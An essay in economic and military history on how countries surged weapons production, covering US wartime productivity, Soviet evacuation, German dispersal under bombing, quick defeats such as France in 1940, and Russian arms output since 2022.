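The economic historian Alexander Field argues that mobilization made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that total factor productivity fell by 1.4 per cent a year over that period, and by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. At the second rate, manufacturing would have been almost a fifth less productive in 1945 than in 1941. Productivity had grown by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941.

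Field's main explanation is that the war forced firms to switch from products they were good at making to ones they had never made. Shortages made matters worse. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Field describes how enemy action cut supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, of petroleum. Firms hoarded scarce materials, and production often stopped and started.

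This is compatible with steep learning curves. A car plant that produces $10 of goods per hour of labour might convert to bombers and produce only $4 an hour at first, before reaching $8. Productivity on the bomber line would have doubled, but the plant would still be a fifth less productive than when it made cars. Ilzetzki measured how much particular lines improved relative to others, which can be a large difference whether productivity in manufacturing as a whole is rising or falling.

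The same thing can happen when a plant changes from one weapon to another. Field (2025), replying to commentators on his book, gives the example of a country that stops building B-24 bombers and starts building B-29s. Costs fall throughout each bomber's production run, so productivity is rising at almost any given time. But the first B-29s cost far more than the last B-24s, and productivity may be no higher at the end than at the beginning.

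Whether bombers became more expensive depends on how many B-24s one B-29 was worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average, but it flew further and carried more. If it was worth three B-24s, bombers had not become more expensive, but if it was worth two, their price had risen by half. There was no market in heavy bombers to show their relative value, and government economists at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat.

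Field uses consumer prices instead, which is also questionable because munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944. He accepts that his estimates for the war years are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948, when most output was civilian again. That comparison supports his claim that the war brought manufacturing little lasting benefit, but it can't show how efficient the factories were in 1944. The economist Robert Gordon, among others, remains unconvinced that productivity fell.

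A loss of overall efficiency may not matter much to a country trying to survive a war. Even if Field's wartime estimates are right, the loss was small compared with the eightfold growth in American munitions output between 1941 and 1943. But it does mean that efficiency gains should not be expected to make up for the resources a surge uses.

### What experience adds to a surge

Production experience begins to accumulate only once a plant is producing, so it can't do much to shorten the early part of the mobilization lag in a new plant. Ford's Willow Run plant took about 17 months from breaking ground to completing its first bomber. In Ilzetzki's data, about nine months passed between spending on aircraft factory buildings and the use of the new floor space.

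A factory can improve quickly once a line is running. The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied a modern car plant starting on new models. Defects per car fell by more than 80 per cent in the first eight weeks, according to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*. A second shift watched the first at work, started seven weeks after it, and avoided its bad start. This is close to a best case, since the plant was making cars and the eight weeks excluded an earlier period of prototypes and training. But it suggests that a factory can pass on much of what it has learned to new workers.

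Changing the design makes some of that knowledge useless. A government that wants the largest possible output should therefore settle on a design early and keep it, even if engineers could offer something better. In war this is often impossible, as American bomber makers found.

Weapons already in production have a different limitation, because their cumulative output can take years to double. A country that has made 1,000 missiles of one type and makes 100 a year would take ten years to double its total. Raising production to 500 a year would shorten that to two years, but on the 20 per cent curve the doubling would still cut the labour per missile by only a fifth. Most of the additional missiles would have to come from more workers, machines and parts.

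## War production under attack in the Soviet Union and Germany

Soviet and German factories had to raise their output under attack, while American factories were beyond the reach of enemy bombers. The German army overran much of the Soviet Union's industrial west in 1941, and British and American bombers hit German industry harder each year from 1942. Both countries still ended up making far more weapons than before the attacks began, although the Soviet economy nearly collapsed in 1942 and the German economy collapsed in the last months of the war.

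### Moving Soviet factories east

The Soviet government had hardly prepared for losing territory. Mark Harrison's *Barbarossa* (1992) describes how the government concentrated specialized arms plants in the exposed south and west, because expanding production there was always cheaper than starting again in the interior. Nobody planned an evacuation, because it had become treasonous to suggest that an invader might get far into the country.

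Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Harrison (2009) writes in *Industry and the Economy* that on the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving it to the Urals. On the third day he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of Mariupol, in Ukraine, and set up a committee to organize the evacuation of industry. Officials gave priority to large arms factories in the path of the German advance, but they had no master plan. A few powerful individuals, such as Lazar Kaganovich and Alexei Kosygin, decided the most important cases, and local managers carried out many moves without waiting for Moscow's permission.

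Each move required a guess about where the front would be. Moving a factory too early lost weeks of production, but everything could be lost if the move came too late. The Germans might catch up with a factory that stopped too soon, yet sending it too far east kept the railway wagons from returning in time for another load. Workers dismantled the machines and loaded them on to trains, which shared the lines with troops and supplies going the other way. There were never enough wagons or people to load them, and thieves looted some of the trains on the way. Harrison estimates that the evacuation took about a million wagonloads in total.

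The first wave of evacuation lasted from late June until the end of 1941, and a smaller one followed in 1942 as the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. Michigan State University's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* counts 1,523 large enterprises involved in defence production among those that moved. It puts the number of people evacuated at 17 to 25 million, most of whom cannot have been factory workers. Nearly half the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others went to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and central Asia. By Harrison's rough estimate, the evacuation involved at most an eighth of Soviet industry's assets. The rest were already beyond the German advance or stayed behind.

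Some factories restarted quickly. The Kharkov tractor factory, evacuated in October 1941, was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Vasilii Emel'ianov, an official whom Stalin sent to restore tank building at Chelyabinsk in the Urals, recalled that the plant could not make turret parts until it had installed a heavy press. Installing the press would have taken four to six months in peacetime. The managers brought in camp beds and food so that work never had to stop, and by Emel'ianov's account the press was running within two weeks.

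Such cases show what a plant with the highest priority could achieve. Elsewhere, the receiving regions had too little housing, food, electricity and transport for the newcomers. Some factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

### How far output fell and how fast it recovered

Soviet arms production rose during the first months of the war and then dropped as factories were being moved by rail. Aircraft output fell from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely 1,000 in the fourth. Output of the two main modern tanks, the T-34 and the KV, fell from 540 a month to 400. In December the aircraft industry met 39 per cent of its plan and engine makers only 24 per cent of theirs, and in early January 1942 shell production was running at 20 to 30 per cent of plan.

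Meanwhile, in a typical week at the worst of that winter, Soviet forces at the front lost a sixth of their aircraft and a tenth of their armoured vehicles. The Soviet Union had begun the war with huge stocks, but losses were so heavy that within months it was fighting largely with newly made weapons.

Soviet arms production began to grow again early in 1942. By the last quarter of that year it was within 5 per cent of its wartime peak, according to Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000). The recovery from the low point therefore took about a year. The table gives his figures for the Soviet Union and Germany, in thousands. Tanks include self-propelled guns, and the German tank figure for 1940 also includes armoured cars.

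| Year | Soviet tanks | Soviet combat aircraft | Soviet guns | German tanks | German combat aircraft | German guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 15 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 1941 | 6.6 | 12.4 | 41 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 22 |
| 1942 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 128 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 41 |
| 1943 | 24.0 | 29.9 | 130 | 10.7 | 19.3 | 74 |
| 1944 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 122 | 18.3 | 34.1 | 148 |

These are the corresponding doubling times, in months.

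| Product | Soviet Union, 1940–42 | Soviet Union, 1942–44 | Germany, 1940–42 | Germany, 1942–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 8 | 104 | 16 | 15 |
| Combat aircraft | 17 | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Guns | 8 | output fell | 9 | 13 |

Soviet output of tanks and guns doubled about as fast as American munitions output did between 1940 and 1943, even as the Soviet Union was losing its best industrial land. The annual totals hide a slump in the winter of 1941, but they show that the Soviet surge ended early. In 1942, when the fighting in the east was most evenly balanced, Soviet factories made four times as many tanks as German factories, three times as many guns and nearly twice as many combat aircraft.

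Soviet civilian production did not recover during the war. Coal and electricity supplies fell by a third between the first and second halves of 1941, and iron and steel supplies by as much as half. Harrison's *The Soviet Union* (1998) reports that civilian industrial output was 60 per cent below its 1940 level in 1942 and still 50 per cent below it in 1944. Total national output was 18 per cent lower in 1945 than in 1940.

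### Why Soviet arms production recovered

The Soviet Union could move evacuated machinery to existing industrial sites in the east because it had built heavy industry there during the 1930s. These sites included a large tractor works at Chelyabinsk, which took in equipment and staff from the Kirov factory. Civilian plants across the country had also done subcontracted arms work before the war, so many already knew how to make military parts when they were ordered to convert.

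Simple designs made it easier to restart a line with new workers. Early in 1944 Germany was producing 42 types of aircraft and 26 types of artillery, while the Soviet Union was producing 18 and 5. German officers wanted specialized weapons and frequent improvements, while Soviet officers accepted fewer types and rougher finishes in return for volume. Harrison thinks this difference in production methods explains the Soviet lead better than resources do, because Germany had the more productive industry. He bases this partly on ruling out alternatives, and says there is still little direct comparison of the two production systems. Still, by 1943 the average Soviet weapon cost three fifths of what it had in 1940.

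Much of the recovery depended on civilians consuming less and working longer hours. Consumption per head fell by around 40 per cent from a level that rearmament had already reduced, and the average working week in industry rose from 48 hours to 54 or 55. Agricultural output in 1942 was about 39 per cent of the 1940 figure. The state could still feed soldiers and arms workers because collectivization, the forced merger of peasant farms in the 1930s, had given it first claim on the harvest. Collectivization had also killed millions of people, so it is not a model for future preparation.

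Allied supplies came too late to explain the surge. They added about 5 per cent to Soviet resources in 1942 and 10 per cent in each of the next two years, by which time arms output was already close to its peak. They mainly relieved an economy that could not have gone on as it was.

### How close the Soviet economy came to collapse

Harrison judges that by the middle of the war the Soviet effort was "surely unsustainable beyond a few more months". In 1942 the country was probably producing too little to both replace its military losses and maintain its population and equipment. It put the army first, so worn-out machines went unreplaced and people starved. Arms factories were in constant danger of running out of steel or power, so a government that cared only about weapons would eventually have been unable to make them.

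*The USSR and Total War* (Harrison, 2005) uses a simple model to show how such a decline could become a collapse. Each citizen chooses between serving the war effort and defecting to look after himself, for example by stealing food or avoiding work. As long as few people defect, the risk of punishment and the shortage of things to steal keep their number down. But every defection reduces output and makes defeat more likely, and the prospect of defeat gives people a reason to seize land or equipment before the enemy arrives. Once enough people have defected, others follow until production stops.

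Harrison claims that the Soviet Union was near collapse in 1942, but does not claim to know how near. German policy helped prevent collapse, because Hitler offered ordinary Russians almost nothing for changing sides. The victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and growing Allied aid then stabilized the economy in 1943. The model explains how the economy could have collapsed suddenly, but it has not been fitted to data, so it does not show how likely that was.

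### German aircraft production under the bombs

Germany had no distant interior to move its factories to, so it scattered them. It had already begun doing this when American bombers made a concentrated attack on aircraft plants in February 1944. On 1 March Speer, the armaments minister, and Erhard Milch, who ran the air force's procurement, set up a Fighter Staff with authority to rush repair crews, materials and labour to damaged plants. The staff also sped up the division of fewer than thirty large airframe complexes into about seven hundred smaller sites, in places such as textile mills, forests and tunnels. Concentration camp prisoners dug many of the tunnels, and great numbers of them died.

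The American government sent a large team of civilian and military analysts, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, to find out what the bombing had done. Its *Summary Report* on the European war (1945) found that the German air force accepted more aircraft in March 1944 than in January, before the February attack. The air force accepted 39,807 aircraft of all types in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942.

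One reason was that the bombs destroyed buildings much more easily than machine tools. Crews could often dig a lathe out of the rubble, repair it and use it in another building. Germany also had spare capacity. Many arms plants had been working a single shift, and the Fighter Staff imposed a 72-hour week. The number of foreign workers and prisoners of war in German war production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce. By then, earlier investment and experience were also raising output.

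The number of aircraft built overstates the growth in the industry's output, because in 1944 the industry concentrated on single-engined fighters, which need far less metal and labour than bombers. Speer's reforms that year cut the number of aircraft types from 42 to 5, which allowed longer production runs but reduced the air force's choice of weapons.

Dispersal caused problems that the totals do not show. Parts that had once crossed a factory floor now travelled between towns by rail. Each small site needed its own tools and supervisors when skilled people were scarce. Parts from different workshops did not always fit together well, and hurried assembly by exhausted and often captive workers made defects more common. Dispersal made the industry harder to destroy by bombing factories, but more dependent on the railways.

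### Did the bombing hold production back?

Bombing may have held back German output even though output rose. Richard Overy (1995), in *Why the Allies Won*, cites a January 1945 assessment in which Speer's ministry blamed bombing for the failure to meet the previous year's plans. Germany had made 35 per cent fewer tanks than planned, 31 per cent fewer aircraft and 42 per cent fewer lorries. These figures probably overstate the loss from bombing, because the plans may have been unrealistic and officials who had missed them had a reason to blame the enemy.

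In *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze (2006) argues that bombing had a large effect earlier than the Survey recognized. British attacks on the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production, began in March 1943. Steel output fell, shortages of components spread, and the growth in arms production that had begun in early 1942 stopped for most of a year. The annual figures in the table do not show this pause because output in 1943 was still well above the average for 1942.

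In Harrison's comparison of the war economies, arms output in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off as each economy approached its limit. German output fit such a curve only if he assumed, implausibly, that production was just beginning its climb when it peaked in July 1944. He attributes the difference mainly to slow mobilization and a weak commitment to mass production. Bombing could also explain part of it, if it first slowed growth and then stopped it before the economy reached its limit.

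### Fuel plants and railways

Germany had little crude oil and made much of its fuel by combining coal with hydrogen under very high pressure. The equipment was very expensive, and before the war the programmes to replace imported oil, rubber and iron ore had together taken 60 per cent of German industrial investment. A fuel plant could not be dispersed among sites such as textile mills and tunnels, because its compressors, pressure vessels and pipes were linked in one continuous process. It was also large and easy to recognize from the air.

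American bombers began a sustained campaign against these plants in May 1944. The Survey found that their output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany was then making more fighters than ever but had too little fuel to train pilots or fly many of its aircraft. The same plants supplied much of the nitrogen for explosives, so ammunition production suffered too.

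The Germans put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing, dispersing and rebuilding the fuel industry. They often got a plant partly running within weeks, but the bombers then returned. Leuna, one of the largest plants, suffered 22 attacks, and its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack until the end of the war.

Germany's railways were spread over the whole country, but they were vulnerable because freight trains had to pass through marshalling yards, where crews sorted the wagons, and most of the coal came from a few districts such as the Ruhr. From September 1944 the Allies attacked the yards and canals heavily. Weekly loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in mid-August to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 by early March 1945. Coal piled up at the mines while power stations and factories ran short of it.

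The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Alfred Mierzejewski's *The Collapse of the German War Economy* (1988) reaches much the same conclusion from German railway records and stresses the interruption of coal traffic. Dispersal made the damage worse, because a factory that got its fighter parts from a dozen towns could not finish a plane if one delivery failed. Allied armies were also taking territory and supplies from Germany by then, so bombing was not the only cause of the collapse.

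### What an attacker with better targeting would change

The Soviet Union could concentrate its aircraft production, the opposite of what Germany did, because German bombers could not seriously threaten plants as distant as the Urals and Siberia. Eight factories built about three quarters of its wartime aircraft, in very long production runs. Longer-range weapons would have removed that protection, though better targeting would not, and the concentration that made Soviet production efficient would then have made it easy to stop. Distance would not protect factories from an attack through software.

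Three large factories built the Soviet Il-2 attack aircraft, so the loss of any one would not have ended production. But an attacker that knew where all three were, and could reach them, might have attacked them all at once or looked for a supplier they shared.

The Allies found such a supplier in and around Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. American bombers raided it in August 1943 and again in October, and output fell sharply. But they took heavy losses in both raids and did not return in force until February. By then the Germans had spread out the machinery, drawn on stocks and redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings. The Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. The Allies had identified the right kind of target but lacked the means to keep hitting it. Speer later claimed that continued attacks would have brought arms production to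 a standstill within four months. That claim is doubtful, because he had reasons to dramatize the difficulties he had overcome and the industry adapted faster than the Allies expected.

In other cases, better information alone would have changed the choice of target. The Allies never made a sustained attack on German electricity, partly because they thought the grid could switch power between regions to cover any loss. The Survey concluded that they were wrong and that the system had been vulnerable. The main attack on fuel did not begin until more than four years into the war. An attacker who understood the economy from the start could have denied Germany much of the time it used to disperse and adapt.

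Such an attacker would also make repair crews less useful by watching for a plant to reopen and striking it again, as the bombers did at Leuna. Spare machine tools would still help against bombs that mostly brought down roofs, but much less against weapons accurate enough to hit the machines. A stock of finished parts kept away from the factory would help against either kind of attack, because assembly could continue during repairs until the stock ran out.

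## Wars lost before industry could mobilize

Soviet and German industry had time to recover from attack because their armies kept fighting. A surge in production can help a country only if its existing forces and stocks last until the new weapons arrive. If a government starts mobilizing before the war, it doesn't have to hold out as long. The United States took about two years from May 1940 to get weapons to its forces in quantity, but 19 months of that had passed before Pearl Harbor. The same condition would apply to a conflict with a hostile AI, however fast it moved.

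The table lists five wars in which the losing side was defeated before it could mobilize its industry. The output comparisons for Poland and France use Mark Harrison's estimates of 1938 GDP, excluding colonies and counting Austria as part of Germany.

| Loser | Decisive phase | Industrial strength | What ended resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1939 | 5 weeks | Output a fifth of Germany's | Encirclement, a Soviet invasion from the east, loss of Warsaw |
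| France, 1940 | 6½ weeks | Output half of Germany's, or a quarter more than Germany's when combined with Britain's | Encirclement of the northern armies, then loss of Paris |
| Egypt, Jordan and Syria, 1967 | 6 days | Imported nearly all major weapons | Loss of air cover, then a disorderly Egyptian retreat |
| Iraq, 1991 | 6 weeks | Imported most major weapons, under embargo since August 1990 | Loss of air cover, damage to command, then a flanking attack on the ground |
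| Iraq, 2003 | 3 weeks | Weakened by 12 years of sanctions | Loss of command and of Baghdad |

All five campaigns lasted less than two months, the shortest lead time that American budget papers give for raising a weapon's output. Even extra shifts in existing factories would have come too late if a country had waited until it was attacked to add them.

None of the losing countries was defeated mainly because it had used up its munitions. Iraq still had thousands of tanks when it lost Kuwait in 1991. On the first morning of the 1967 war, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force, largely on the ground, and the Egyptian army then retreated from Sinai, abandoning much of its equipment. The Soviet Union replaced much of that equipment within months, but the fighting had ended after six days. A larger stockpile helps a country survive longer only if its army can stay organized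 enough to use it.

The fall of a capital doesn't always end the fighting. After American troops took Baghdad in April 2003, insurgents fought on for years, largely with weapons and explosives left over from the old army. But they had no arms industry to expand, so their war provides little evidence about surging production.

### France in 1940

French strategy in 1939 depended on having time to mobilize. According to *Tactical Effectiveness of the French Air Force*, by the French air force officer Xavier Gallais (2018), French leaders expected a long war. They planned to hold the Germans at the fortified frontier and in the Low Countries while French industry caught up and until powerful allies such as the United States could intervene. The French stayed on the defensive while most of the German army was fighting in Poland, because they did not consider themselves ready. This gave French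 factories eight more months, but it also let Germany defeat Poland and then turn west.

The French aircraft industry's workforce had fallen from 183,000 at the end of the First World War to 3,700 in the 1920s. In 1933 the air ministry ordered 1,365 aircraft for delivery in under two years from an industry that could barely make 300 a year. The last of them arrived in 1938, already outdated. Large investments began only that year, under the air minister Guy La Chambre. France therefore had about two years between the start of this investment and its defeat, roughly the time the United States needed after May 1940.

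Gallais reprints monthly figures for aircraft production.

| Month | Built | Planned | Built as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | 298 | no figure | no figure |
| October 1939 | 254 | 422 | 60% |
| November 1939 | 296 | 615 | 48% |
| December 1939 | 314 | 640 | 49% |
| January 1940 | 358 | 805 | 44% |
| February 1940 | 279 | 995 | 28% |
| March 1940 | 364 | 1,185 | 31% |
| April 1940 | 330 | 1,375 | 24% |
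| May 1940 | 434 | 1,678 | 26% |

Aircraft output rose by 46 per cent between September and May, a doubling time of about 15 months. Most of that increase came in May, when the German attack had already begun. The plan assumed much faster growth, and from October to May the industry built only about a third of the aircraft planned.

Many of the new aircraft could not fight. To save time, manufacturers delivered them without much of their equipment, so new fighters reached their units lacking a gunsight or a radio. Pilots who were sent back to the depots for replacements found hundreds of fighters lined up, many without working guns. The air force had also neglected to provide ferry pilots, so men left the front to collect aircraft. By 15 May one fighter group had only seven of its 34 aircraft available. On 5 June only about 30 per cent of the air force's aircraft were ready for use, and six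 bomber groups had 111 modern bombers but only 27 crews.

By then the army had lost the decisive battle. German forces crossed the Meuse around Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies that had advanced into Belgium. The retreat also disrupted the air force. Pilots could fly to new airfields, but their mechanics had to travel on roads crowded with refugees, and the Germans captured the ground crews of two fighter groups on 25 May. A second German offensive began on 5 June, Paris fell on 14 June, and the armistice took effect on 25 June. According to Gallais, the air force had more fighters when France signed the armistice than when the battle began.

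More aircraft might have helped, since Germany began the campaign with about 1,250 fighters against fewer than 920 modern Allied ones, according to the history site HistoryNet. But the Allies lost despite having more tanks than the Germans and nearly twice as many guns. Gallais blames much of the French air force's failure on poor organization and doctrine, including scattering its fighters among different armies. Projections made after the defeat suggested that its supply system would probably have forced it to stop fighting by mid-July anyway. Meeting the production plan would therefore probably not have saved France unless the air force had also found the crews, parts and equipment to use the aircraft.

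The French government could have fought on from North Africa, where 48 air groups had already moved by the armistice, but it would have had to leave its factories behind in mainland France. Harrison reports that the occupiers took 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. A country that loses quickly may leave much of its industry intact for the winner to use.

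### When the first attack failed

Britain lost most of its army's heavy equipment in the same campaign. The evacuation from Dunkirk rescued about 338,000 Allied soldiers, but the British left behind nearly 2,500 guns and 64,000 vehicles. Britain had time to replace these because Germany could not land an army across the Channel without first controlling the air and sea. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, had also refused to commit all his fighter aircraft to France, and by the end of May only 40 were still operating from French airfields.

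Britain's mobilization was further along too. It had been building up its air force since the 1930s and had built reserve plants for wartime, called shadow factories. Harrison describes them as insurance in case appeasement and deterrence failed. In 1940 British factories built more aircraft than German ones, so the air force could replace many of its losses during the battle. Supplies from the Empire and the United States helped Britain keep fighting afterwards.

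In 1941 the Soviet Union lost far more men and territory than France had. German armies took about three million prisoners that year, many of them in encirclements. But Moscow was some 1,000 kilometres from the frontier, and the Soviet government could keep forming new armies behind the ones it lost. It also had large stocks of weapons, having become the world's biggest arms producer by the late 1930s. The Soviet army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December, before arms output had recovered.

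The Pacific Ocean protected the United States. The attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged much of the Pacific Fleet's battleship force but missed its aircraft carriers, which were away. In June 1942 the US Navy sank four Japanese carriers at Midway, using three carriers that had all entered service before Pearl Harbor. The Essex-class carriers, the large class built during the war, did not see combat until 1943.

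Ukraine's case resembles these more than France's. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and tried to seize Kyiv, but had withdrawn from the area by early April. The campaign for the capital lasted about as long as the whole war in Poland in 1939. Ukraine had a large territory to defend in depth and big stocks of Soviet-era artillery and air-defence missiles, and it had moved many of its aircraft and air defences shortly before the first strikes. Allies supplied anti-tank weapons before and during the battle, and later sent artillery and shells from their own stocks.

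None of the four countries stopped the first offensive with a production surge begun after the attack. They survived on weapons they already had or were already making, helped by geography and, in some cases, allies. This fits Harrison's judgement that Axis military failures, more than economic weakness, ended the first phase of the Second World War.

### Why richer coalitions won the long wars

In *Why the Rich Won*, Mark Harrison (2004) argues that economic strength began to matter only after the attackers' plans for a quick victory had failed, at the Battle of the Marne in the First World War and the Battle of Moscow in the Second. He calls the expectation of quick victory "exactly right" for the Axis from 1937 until the spring of 1941. That is hard to reconcile with the war in China, which Japan attacked in 1937 and was still fighting in 1945. Harrison's earlier overview explains that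 China was too large for Japan to occupy completely.

After the first offensives failed, the Allies could supply more weapons. In the Second World War they fielded 1.4 times as many soldiers as the Axis, measured in years of service, but made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft and 4.3 times as many armoured vehicles. Superior numbers also made mistakes less damaging. Harrison observes that the Allies could withstand a failure like Gallipoli in 1915, while the Axis could not withstand Stalingrad.

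He accepts that leadership and morale matter, but thinks the two sides usually became more equal in both as a war went on, because defeated armies learned and tightened discipline. France in 1940 is one of his few examples of an army whose morale failed. If he is right, superior skill matters most at the beginning of a war, before the losing side has time to adapt.

Time also allowed the coalitions to grow. In 1938 the home economies of Britain and France were together 0.7 times as large as those of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. By 1942 France had fallen, but the United States and the Soviet Union had joined Britain, and the ratio of Allied to Axis economies, still measured by prewar output, was 2.1. Much of the Allied advantage therefore came from new members rather than from industrial expansion.

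Richer countries also mobilized a larger share of their GDP. Harrison compares 14 cases from the two wars by how much government or military spending rose as a share of GDP in the first full year of fighting. After adjusting for distance and the Soviet command economy, his estimate implies that a country with twice the prewar income per head shifted about 19 percentage points more of its GDP to war.

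His explanation centres on food. In a poor country, the army took young men and horses from the farms while factories stopped making the cloth and tools that peasants bought. Peasants had little reason to sell their crops, so they ate more of them, and food prices in the towns soared. Governments made this worse by forcing down the prices they paid farmers. Industrial workers went hungry even where the country had enough food overall. British and American farmers, by contrast, got higher prices and produced more.

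The link between wealth and total output is less certain. Across 20 cases, prewar income and the difference between the two wars explain about three fifths of the variation in how GDP changed. But when Harrison also includes distance from the fighting, the effect of income is no longer statistically significant, because the richer countries tended to be further away. Harrison can't tell from these data how much of their growth came from wealth rather than distance.

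Harrison also warns against applying these patterns outside the period from 1914 to 1945. Before then, most societies were too poor to spare half their income for war. Since then, nuclear weapons have allowed a small rich country or a large poor one to acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars, without mobilizing its economy.

### Which wars leave production records

The best-known surges come from countries that survived long enough to complete them. Suppose aggressors attack ten countries that each need 18 months to mobilize. Six collapse within three months, while the other four hold out and multiply their arms output. A historian of wartime production would have full records of only the four successful surges, although most of the countries attacked never increased their output.

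Harrison measures output growth from 1938 to 1942 in eleven countries, but his sample excludes Poland and France, which were defeated early in the Second World War. France is also missing from his comparison of six countries' first full year of war spending. Including France would probably weaken the link between wealth and wartime output, since it was richer than Italy or Japan and its GDP fell every year under occupation.

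The famous production surges therefore overstate a country's typical chance of achieving one. There is also a bias in the other direction, because attackers tend to avoid countries they expect to hold out, so countries with strong industry and defensible borders may be missing from the record. The nine cases described here can't settle how large either bias is, because they are well known for their clear outcomes.

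## Russia's war economy since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with an estimated 20 million shells, rockets and mortar rounds in its depots, thousands of old tanks in storage and a network of Soviet-built arms plants that were partly idle. Its first offensive failed, and the war has since lasted long enough for Russian arms production to affect the fighting. Russia raised its arms output several-fold while most of its economy stayed civilian.

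Russia keeps its production figures secret, so nearly all estimates come from foreign intelligence services or from analysts working with satellite images and freight records. Ukrainian officials supply many of these estimates, and they have reason to stress Russian strength when asking allies for air defences.

### How Russia raised output

The first gains in output came mainly from existing plants. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* (2026) attributes the growth in ammunition output in 2022 and 2023 mainly to idle capacity returned to use, and later growth to large investments. The service's *Russian military industry* (early 2024) reports that from the summer of 2022 the defence ministry and arms makers surveyed the plants, looked for bottlenecks and agreed on what to expand.

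Uralvagonzavod, Russia's largest tank factory, received an order for 400 tanks soon after the invasion, an employee of its state-owned parent company told Novaya Gazeta Europe (*The barren barrels*, 2022). The factory now works two shifts almost without a break and has cut its output of railway wagons to make room for military orders (Centrum.cz, *Nová dodávka T-90M a T-72B3M*).

Factories had to pay for machines and materials before they could deliver anything. *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that part of the money came from bank loans that the state directed to defence contractors and kept out of the defence budget. Arms plants also offered higher wages, which drew workers away from civilian employers.

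Some civilian plants became military suppliers. In *Explosive growth*, Zayakin (2026) traced railway shipments of chemicals to find out where Russia makes its explosives, and found that a pulp and paper mill at Bratsk in Siberia had begun supplying the ammunition industry with chlorates, which go into explosives and rocket fuel. Russia had barely made long-range drones before the war, so it needed new factories to build them. The largest are in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, where workers mould carbon-fibre airframes and assemble drones on partly automated lines.

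### Artillery ammunition

The Estonian service's estimates cover shells, rockets and mortar rounds of 100 millimetres or more.

| Year | Output (millions) | Doubling time since previous year (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.4 | |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 2023 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 2025 | 7.0 | 19 |

Output doubled about every 12 months over the whole period. In 2025, howitzer shells made up just under half of the total and mortar rounds about a third.

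The early figures include old shells that factories had refurbished. In 2022 Russia made about 600,000 new rounds, so roughly 400,000 of that year's total of one million were probably refurbished. The 2023 total also includes both new and refurbished shells. In early 2024 the service expected the supply of shells worth refurbishing to run out that year, so most of the 2025 output was probably new.

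Zayakin found that explosives production has only tripled since before the war, far less than the seventeenfold rise in ammunition. The figures could both be right, because explosives have other uses and shells may have taken a small share of them in peacetime.

For the first two years, Russia relied mainly on stockpiled artillery ammunition. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service estimated that Russian forces had fired 12 to 17 million rounds by early 2024, while factories had produced or refurbished only about 4.5 million. At least 7.5 million must have come from existing stocks and imports. Russia still had to ration ammunition, and daily fire fell from as many as 60,000 rounds in the spring of 2022 to between 10,000 and 15,000 by the second half of 2023.

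Russia has imported another 5 to 7 million rounds from North Korea and Iran since 2023. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated that North Korea alone sent 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025, while South Korean intelligence put the North Korean total at about 12 million by July 2025. Zayakin prefers the lower range because South Korea published no evidence for its figure.

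According to Ukrainian assessments, North Korea supplied about half the ammunition Russia fired in late 2025. Yet Russian factories were making an estimated 19,000 rounds a day by then, more than the army was firing. Either Russia was stockpiling much of its own output, as Estonia's intelligence service believes, or the production estimate is too high.

### Tanks

Estimates of tank production vary even more, partly because rebuilt tanks can be mistaken for new ones. Most of the disagreement is about the T-90M, Russia's most modern tank in regular production. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of open-source investigators, estimates that Uralvagonzavod made 60 to 70 in 2022, 140 to 180 in 2023 and perhaps more than 200 in 2024. If it made 65 in 2022 and 200 in 2024, output doubled about every 15 months.

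Other estimates of T-90M production are far lower. The military analyst Michael Kofman estimated that Russia built 28 to 30 new T-90Ms in 2024 and rebuilt about 60 more from older T-90s, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Capable of Producing Up to 300 T-90M Tanks Per Year*. Sergio Miller, a former British Army intelligence officer, doubts that the factory finishes even 100 a year (Euromaidan Press' *How many T-90M tanks is Russia building* (2025)).

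The higher figures fit better with analysts' findings about the tank fleet. The defence information company Janes estimates that Russia had about 50 T-90Ms in early 2022 and 500 in September 2025 (*Russia regenerates its tank force*, 2025), an increase of roughly 125 a year before counting any tanks built to replace losses. Leaked plans obtained by Frontelligence Insight (2025) call for a total of 1,118 T-90Ms and tanks of a new variant between 2027 and 2029, with output in 2028 nearly 80 per cent above that of 2024. If 2028 is an average year in the plan, Russia made about 210 in 2024. But neither source shows how many of these tanks had new hulls.

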